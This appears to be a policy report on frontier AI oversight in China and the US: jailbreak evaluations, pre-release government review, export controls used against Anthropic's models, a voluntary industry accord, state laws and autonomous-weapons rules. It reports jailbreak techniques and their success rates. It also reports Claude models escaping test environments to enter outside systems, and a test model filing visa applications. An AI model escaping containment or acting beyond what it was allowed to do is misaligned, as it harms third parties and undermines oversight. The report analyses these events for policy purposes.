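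Chinese scientists already work closely with foreign colleagues on severe risks. Yao, Xue, Zhou and Concordia AI's Brian Tse all served as individuals on the steering committee of a 2026 report on AI safety research (Casper and Mindermann, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, 2026). At a meeting in London that April, Chinese and Western scientists warned that people with little technical skill might gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year (清华大学智能产业研究院, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). The scientists called on governments to work together but could not commit any government to do so.

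### A Chinese test of 38 models

In July 2026 the data company Dongbi and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published an evaluation of 38 Chinese and foreign models (Shen, 2026, *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*). The testers wrote 313 high-risk questions about science and technology and put them to the models, first plainly and then with several kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). They also checked the scientific reliability of the answers against about 94,000 research documents and 34,000 encyclopedia entries.

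| How the testers asked | Attempts that got past the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Plainly | 7.6% |
| With an emotional appeal and examples | 26.5% |
| With an emotional appeal | 30.7% |
| With text that pushes the model to start by agreeing | 43.4% |
| Inside an invented scenario | 51.3% |
| Inside an invented scenario, with examples | 53.8% |

When questions came with an invented scenario and examples, 21 of the 38 models refused less than half the time. A regulator who asked only the plain questions would have missed this and thought the models fairly safe. Of the answers the models gave, 55.1% were both fairly reliable and highly open to misuse. The testers pointed out that accuracy makes an answer to a malicious question more dangerous. They advised companies not to rely on keyword filters alone and to keep testing their models with new attacks.

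These results are good evidence that people can get around refusals, but weaker evidence about weapons, because the testers judged written answers and did not measure whether a beginner could do more harm with a model's help than with a search engine. The testers also had no power over the models, so companies could ignore their ranking.

### Why no body both tests and stops models

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can take a chatbot offline, but it can require a filing only once a company offers a service to the public. The research institutes can test a model earlier if its developer lets them, but they cannot order the developer to do anything. The police and intelligence ministries have expertise in cyberattacks and enforcement powers, but assessing frontier models is not their main job.

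Evaluators may also need information that governments keep secret to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. Asia Society finds that China's technical institutes do not appear to have the necessary ties to cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, or to police channels that would allow classified testing. CnAISDA seems to have good relations with the leading Chinese companies, but Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with them as CAISI, the US government's testing centre, does with American companies.

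Control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk. They think Chinese officials hope that technical standards and evaluations will limit the dangers without burdensome new regulation. An evaluator with the power to hold back a company's best model would impose such a burden and take authority away from ministries that already compete over AI.

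### Safety on the leadership's agenda

There is good evidence that China's leaders take AI safety seriously. In February 2025 the Party and the State Council published a revised national emergency plan that includes AI safety incidents among the dangers officials must prepare for. Two months later Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. TC260 repeated that call in version 3.0 and also asked for timely action against risks to human survival.

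Formal powers may also matter less in a Party-state than elsewhere. Asia Society expects warnings from the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly, because Cai Qi, who oversees the regulator, is also Xi's chief of staff. Once convinced of a danger, the leaders could simply tell a company to stop. But someone would first have to discover the danger, and an emergency plan mostly covers what to do after something has gone wrong.

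Beijing had not set up a dedicated agency to evaluate frontier AI risks when Asia Society reviewed the system in mid-2026. The closest thing to a national decision that year was a June guideline from the market regulator and the planning commission (NDRC), summarised in *两部门推动人工智能计量体系和能力建设* (Su, 2026). The guideline supports a national centre for measurement technology, along with standard equipment and test datasets for AI. Such a centre could make tests more reliable, but the guideline mainly concerns AI uses in 14 fields, such as manufacturing, medicine and transport.

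Two other projects also emphasize everyday problems. In July, Chinese authorities began work on a safety benchmark for large models that addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). In September, a Shanghai testing centre opened a public platform that helps companies, especially smaller ones, meet safety rules. According to the Shanghai cyberspace office, the platform checks models for illegal content, bias and factual errors, and can also look for missing labels, deepfakes and insecure code. The office's description does not mention tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

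## How the US government reviews frontier models before release

American evaluators have tested frontier models for dangerous abilities since 2024, while China's filing test barely checks for them. But no US statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The government first forced a model off the market in June 2026, ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary review.

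Both steps followed the April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model from Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the White House began work on an order about frontier models.

### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems, also covers frontier models in its third section (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). According to Lawfare, an earlier draft asked companies for 90 days of access to a new model. The version Trump signed asks for up to 30 days.

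The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, 60 days to design the review. They had to consult the White House's cyber director and science adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST, its standards agency. Their tasks included developing a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's cyber abilities. In such a test, a model might have to find an unknown flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

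The NSA's director sets that threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian regulator, which is a good reason to choose it. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own interest in early access to a model that finds unknown flaws.

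| Step | What the order provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Secret tests of cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA, after consulting others |
| Designation as "covered" | A threshold based on the benchmark | Director of the NSA, after consulting others |
| Early access | Up to 30 days for the government | The developer, who may decline |
| Trusted partners | Early users who help protect critical infrastructure | The developer and the government together |
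| Public release | No approval needed under the order | The developer |

The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, not before public release. The public could therefore wait longer. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing those partners. Early access to a powerful model could be worth a lot of money.

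A developer can decline to take part at any stage, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that there could be gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for its part of the plan, a clearinghouse where the government and companies find and fix software vulnerabilities.

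The benchmark is also limited to cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

### Anthropic withdraws two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous requests. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic try to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The review in Trump's order did not exist yet, because the agencies had until 1 August to design it.

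Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and the administration had asked it for feedback, according to a person familiar with its discussions. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then held tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and how officials spent a day trying to persuade the company to pull Fable voluntarily.

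That failed. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

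Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable so that it identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

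Anthropic's comparison is fairly good evidence that this technique added little danger, although the company had an obvious interest in the result. It doesn't show whether a better technique could have gotten more out of Fable.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. By then the company was training a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

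Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after what he described as an evaluation of the "diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. Anthropic had already restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations under the 26 June letter. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

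### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited release. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

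The administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch on about 8 July. The company had delayed less than two weeks, in response to a request rather than a legal order. But the request came while OpenAI's main competitor's best models were off the market because of a letter from the Commerce Secretary.

### How export law can reach a model already on sale

Export controls usually apply when a product leaves the country, so they do little about a product that a foreign customer already has. Fable runs only on servers belonging to Anthropic and its cloud partners, and users access it over the internet. If every use by a foreigner counts as a new export, the government can block further foreign use even after millions of people have used the model.

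Commerce did this with an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence. The letter could also cover people in the United States because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

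The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

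Both grounds have weaknesses. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, including those from allies such as Canada. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code, and Fable's users don't receive the model's weights. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS control remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

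The government's best reply is probably that a foreign user could extract much of the technology without ever seeing the weights, by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do it to its models. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts this argument because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct their source code. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner.

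This approach would also work badly for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the weights, no company can revoke their access, and the export rules exempt most software that is already public.

### What a company can do about such an order

A company can apply for the licence or, as Anthropic did, negotiate. The export regulations also let it appeal in writing within 45 days to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. The restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. Anthropic's letter came from Kessler's boss, Lutnick, so Kessler would have had to overrule him to grant an appeal.

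Courts offer companies only limited help against export controls. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argued in a lawsuit on 23 June that officials had exceeded their powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block.

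Just Security had argued that courts would immediately block a licensing scheme with no plausible basis in statute. Lutnick's order did cite a statute, and it lasted only 18 days, less time than many courts need to rule. Other agencies had no formal chance to object either. Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026).

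### CAISI tests models but cannot stop them

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST in November 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company.

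In November 2024, the institute and its British counterpart released a joint evaluation of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards.

Trump cancelled Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), emphasising national security and foreign competitors. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When tested with a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

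More leading laboratories have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that prefers such agreements to new regulation. But in April 2026 the administration removed the centre's head after four days in the job, and CAISI has reportedly paused publication of its evaluations.

The Fable case shows why published evaluations would help. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Without CAISI's own results, outsiders have only the company's account and can't see which attacks the researchers tried. If CAISI already held this view on 12 June, Lutnick restricted a model whose safeguards his department's experts rated highly. Kessler's testimony doesn't establish whether Lutnick consulted them. The gap between expertise and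 authority that Asia Society describes can apparently exist within a single department.

Trump's order does not name CAISI. The agencies in charge of the review only have to consult CAISI's parent agency, NIST. The NSA decides which models are covered. CAISI still has its agreements and working relationships with the companies, but a company can ignore a bad result from CAISI unless another part of the government acts on it.

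### The nuclear laboratories' classified tests

Models need separate testing for nuclear weapons risks because much of the information evaluators need is secret. An AI company's engineers generally can't tell whether a model's advice on building a bomb would work. Specialists at the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and at national laboratories such as Los Alamos can judge this, and they have classified facilities for the work.

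The NNSA began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. Its specialists questioned a version of Claude in a secure environment and then gave the company an unclassified list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to write test conversations and build a classifier that separates dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones, such as a student asking about reactors. In August 2025, the two organisations reported that the classifier was right about 96% of the time in preliminary tests. The tests used artificial conversations, so they are weaker evidence of how it handles real users. The arrangement shows how the government can improve a company's safeguards without handing over nuclear secrets.

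The legal basis for these tests has changed. In National Security Memorandum-25, Biden told the Energy Department to develop classified testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. Trump cancelled that memorandum in June 2026. Its replacement, NSPM-11, directs the Energy Secretary and others to work with industry on the security of advanced AI, which could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The executive order on pre-release review does not mention the Energy Department. Nuclear testing of commercial models therefore depends heavily on companies' cooperation, and the department would probably need help from Commerce or the White House to hold back a model that failed.

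### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now effectively licenses frontier models. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But the government now sets the standard a model must meet, helps choose who gets early access and, in the case of GPT-5.6, decided when the public could use it. The action against Anthropic gave every other developer a reason to agree to the government's requests.

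Conner's main worry is favouritism. The government could, hypothetically, give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delay a company whose competitor has ties to the president's family. But Anthropic was already in court with the Department of War when Lutnick's letter arrived, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company motivated the decision.

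Some commentators on the right agree that the order amounts to licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", as its author first predicted when Trump signed it. In October, Emil Michael of the administration's AI task force said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). His comment makes it less likely that the June action was a one-off.

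The administration can point to the order's text, under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Anthropic released Fable without a permit, and both companies' models were widely available within weeks of the restrictions. The finished review framework also doesn't cover open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

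However, the disclaimer only limits how officials can read one section of the order, and does not affect the export powers that Commerce already had. The administration can truthfully say that the order did not create a licence while using a different law to get much the same result.

The June cases are strong evidence that the government can delay or withdraw a model when it wants to, but weaker evidence that every developer must routinely wait for approval. In one respect, American developers have less certainty than Chinese ones. A Chinese company can read the national standard, test its chatbot against it and receive a filing number. An American company faces a secret benchmark, and even if it cooperates with the government before a launch, it can still receive an order three days later.

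Conner wants Congress to give the executive the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic took a similar position on the evening it switched off Fable. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

### The framework remains secret

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in *Lawfare* that October, listed some of what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

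Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued to enforce the request (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed the request to the framework, the terms given to companies in the cybersecurity clearinghouse, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangements. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the narrowing as an agreement with the government.

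The White House cyber director's office nevertheless withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, in a letter dated 30 October that became public in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the accompanying index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

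The office cited three exemptions for that document. They protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations or legal advice. Courts are often sceptical when an agency uses the deliberations exemption to hide a policy it has already adopted. But the government needs only one valid exemption, and judges rarely overrule officials on what should be classified.

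## The White House Accord and the limits of voluntary oversight

The government's framework for reviewing models is secret, but its main agreement on how companies should control them is public. On 29 September 2026, President Trump posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to Truth Social. The accord is two pages long, including one page for signatures.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so later White House statements name SpaceX instead. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*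 (2023) summarises those commitments.

The accord uses "superintelligence" to mean AI, though researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in almost every field. Trump signed Executive Order 14434 the same day, telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and leaves statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to propose a new definition for Congress to consider, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reported that some agencies were still saying "AI" in early December.

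### Four layers of control

The accord's first layer is a company's own controls. Companies should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, and watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They should also keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

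In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

For example, a company might try to prevent another escape by blocking a test model's internet access and setting an alarm for unexpected connections. The internal team would try to get past the block, and the auditor would judge whether the team had tried hard enough. If the block failed, the board committee would ask management why.

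Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But the accord creates no duties like those the law imposes on financial reporting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives of public companies must certify their accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones, and a separate body inspects the audit firms.

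Under the accord, the auditor also assesses whether the controls work, which isn't quite the same as assessing whether the model is dangerous. A company could have excellent monitoring and still release a model that the monitoring had shown to be risky.

### What the December meeting added

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

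| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and review compliance | January 2027 |

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is any good, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The board commitment is the weakest, because each company only "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that the companies will write the standards themselves. The accord commits them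 to meet regularly to develop common standards, but a company could probably satisfy the January deadline with fairly undemanding standards.

### An intelligence chief in charge

The task force is officially called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Department of War, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

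At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day work period ending in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models and accountability for them (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

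Before that meeting, the task force had already taken what *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described as its first "action". It did so because a model that Anthropic was testing had, according to a State Department spokesman, submitted visa applications. The task force has told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). But it has no statutory authority, so an agency that does would have to impose any punishment.

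As director of national intelligence, Clayton has access to secret information about foreign hackers and weapons programmes, which could help him judge how much damage a model might do. He also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows what makes an audit useful. But his current job is to coordinate spy agencies, and it gives him no general power to regulate companies. Those agencies work in secret and have their own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The public may therefore learn little about what the task force asks of companies or how it weighs safety against intelligence value.

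The vice chairs' agencies don't fill the gap. The Department of War can refuse to buy a model, and the personnel office manages federal employees. The FTC can sue companies, but mainly for deceiving consumers, treating them unfairly or restricting competition.

### If an auditor finds a dangerous model

Suppose that in March 2027 an auditor finds that a finished model would help an amateur make a nerve agent, and that the company's safeguards don't prevent it. The auditor reports this to the board committee. Under ordinary corporate law, the board can order management to hold the model back. How much this protects the public depends on the company. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, for example, and could replace directors who defied him.

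If the board allows the release, the accord gives the auditor no way to stop it. The auditor could resign or, if the contract permits, warn the public. Clayton could ask the company to wait. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, could confirm the danger but could not block the release either.

The FTC could sue for deception if a company ignored its auditor while telling customers that it followed the accord. Such a case could take years, though, and a company that openly released a model against its auditor's advice might not have deceived anyone.

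That leaves export controls, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic in June. He could send the company another letter requiring a licence for foreign users, which might again force it to switch the model off for everyone, possibly within hours. But the legal basis is disputed, the letter would not directly forbid use by Americans, and the letter would come too late if the company had already published the model's weights.

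So the company is the only party with a clear legal right to stop the release. The Commerce Department might also be able to stop it under the Export Control Reform Act, if the courts accepted the department's reading of the law. The accord could help officials learn of a danger sooner, but only if the company told them, because the auditor's reports go to the board.

### Binding laws in California and New York

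Two states have passed laws specifically on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law exactly a year before the accord. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
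| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same thresholds |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | Similar |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| External audit | Not required | Not required |
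| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

California law requires a company's published framework to explain how it decides whether to release a model and how it assesses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The company must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. China's filing system does not cover those models. The California law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

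Neither state can stop the release of the model in the nerve agent example. New York came closest in June 2025, when its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

The fines are small for these companies, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. A public lawsuit by a state attorney general would probably worry a company more. California also requires a company to keep the promises in its own framework, which the accord does not. If a developer voluntarily promised in its framework not to release a model its auditor had rejected, California could penalise it for breaking that promise.

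State reporting duties are also fairly narrow. If a model submitted visa applications during a test, that probably would not count as a critical safety incident in California unless the model's actions had injured someone or revealed a much higher risk of catastrophe. The task force's request for reports seems broader, but companies can't be fined for ignoring it.

### The attempt to override state law

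Many in the industry say that fifty sets of state rules would slow American developers down, and the administration agrees. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed.

Trump turned to executive power in December 2025. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and put conditions on some broadband funding for states that had them. To defeat California's law in court, the government would have to show that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, but no federal statute covers frontier model safety. The Supreme Court also made it harder to argue that a state law is unconstitutional because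 of its effects on other states when it let California ban the sale of certain pork in 2023, even though the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere.

In its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the White House (2026) asked Congress to override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as protecting children. The framework is a set of recommendations and has no legal force.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a law overriding state AI rules nor one requiring developers to test, audit or delay frontier models. It had passed narrower laws. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research and contains the definition of AI that Trump's renaming order uses. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours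 of a valid request.

If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the companies would keep their voluntary commitments and lose most of their binding duties on frontier safety.

### The case for voluntary terms

Vance said at the accord's launch that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump argued that the companies should police themselves. He called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*).

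Speed is the best argument for this approach. The companies agreed to their first deadlines nine weeks after signing, whereas New York's law will take effect about eighteen months after the legislature first passed it. The accord also calls for external audits, which neither state requires. Engineers still disagree about how to test frontier models, and companies can change a voluntary standard faster than Congress can amend a statute. The accord itself says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

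Critics answer that companies are least likely to keep their promises when doing so is expensive. A company that delays its best model for safety reasons may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Even Anthropic, which signed the accord, had joined critics such as Adam Conner in supporting a legal power to hold back dangerous models.

The record of the 2023 commitments supports the critics. All of the accord's six signatories except xAI had already promised the Biden administration internal and external testing before release. Nvidia was among the eight companies that joined in the second round (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies' public conduct against those commitments, and the average was only a little over half the available points. Some companies may have done more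 than they disclosed, but outsiders had no way to check.

The accord's defenders can reply that these commitments are not entirely voluntary, because the June export controls showed companies what the administration might do if they refused to cooperate. That threat may well make companies keep their promises, but compliance then depends on which companies officials choose to threaten. A future administration could also drop the accord without asking Congress.

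## The US rules on autonomous weapons

The accord relies on companies' promises, but military staff in the Department of War have to follow Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a new version in January 2023, and Congress did not vote on either one.

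### Is the 2023 version still in force?

In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on military AI, Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treated the update as still pending, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it. The 2023 text is the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force.

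The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what an update would change. The new text has to fit the White House policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, although it criticises America's competitors for neglecting "appropriate human oversight". The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could signal a major policy change, but the memorandum's wording would also allow minor edits.

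### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has activated it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition also covers weapons that an operator can watch and override.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can do other tasks itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, ranking them and steering towards the chosen one. A "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank doesn't count, so a weapon that attacks any T-72 it finds is autonomous.

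Designers of both kinds must make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but the US government told a UN meeting in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

This standard doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander who sends a weapon into a desert where scouts have seen only enemy armour, and limits its flight to an hour, has already exercised some judgment. Many campaigners want a stricter standard, usually called "meaningful human control", that would involve a person more directly in each attack.

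The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

### One weapon's route to approval

Suppose the Army wants a new loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. If a soldier picks out a tank on the video feed before the dive, the munition is semi-autonomous and needs no special approval. If it must also work when the enemy jams the video link, it has to recognise and attack tanks without a soldier's help. That makes it autonomous, and it needs two senior reviews even if it only sometimes works this way.

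The Army can do early research without senior approval because the first review comes only before "formal development". By that point the Army has reduced the main technical risks and finished a preliminary design.

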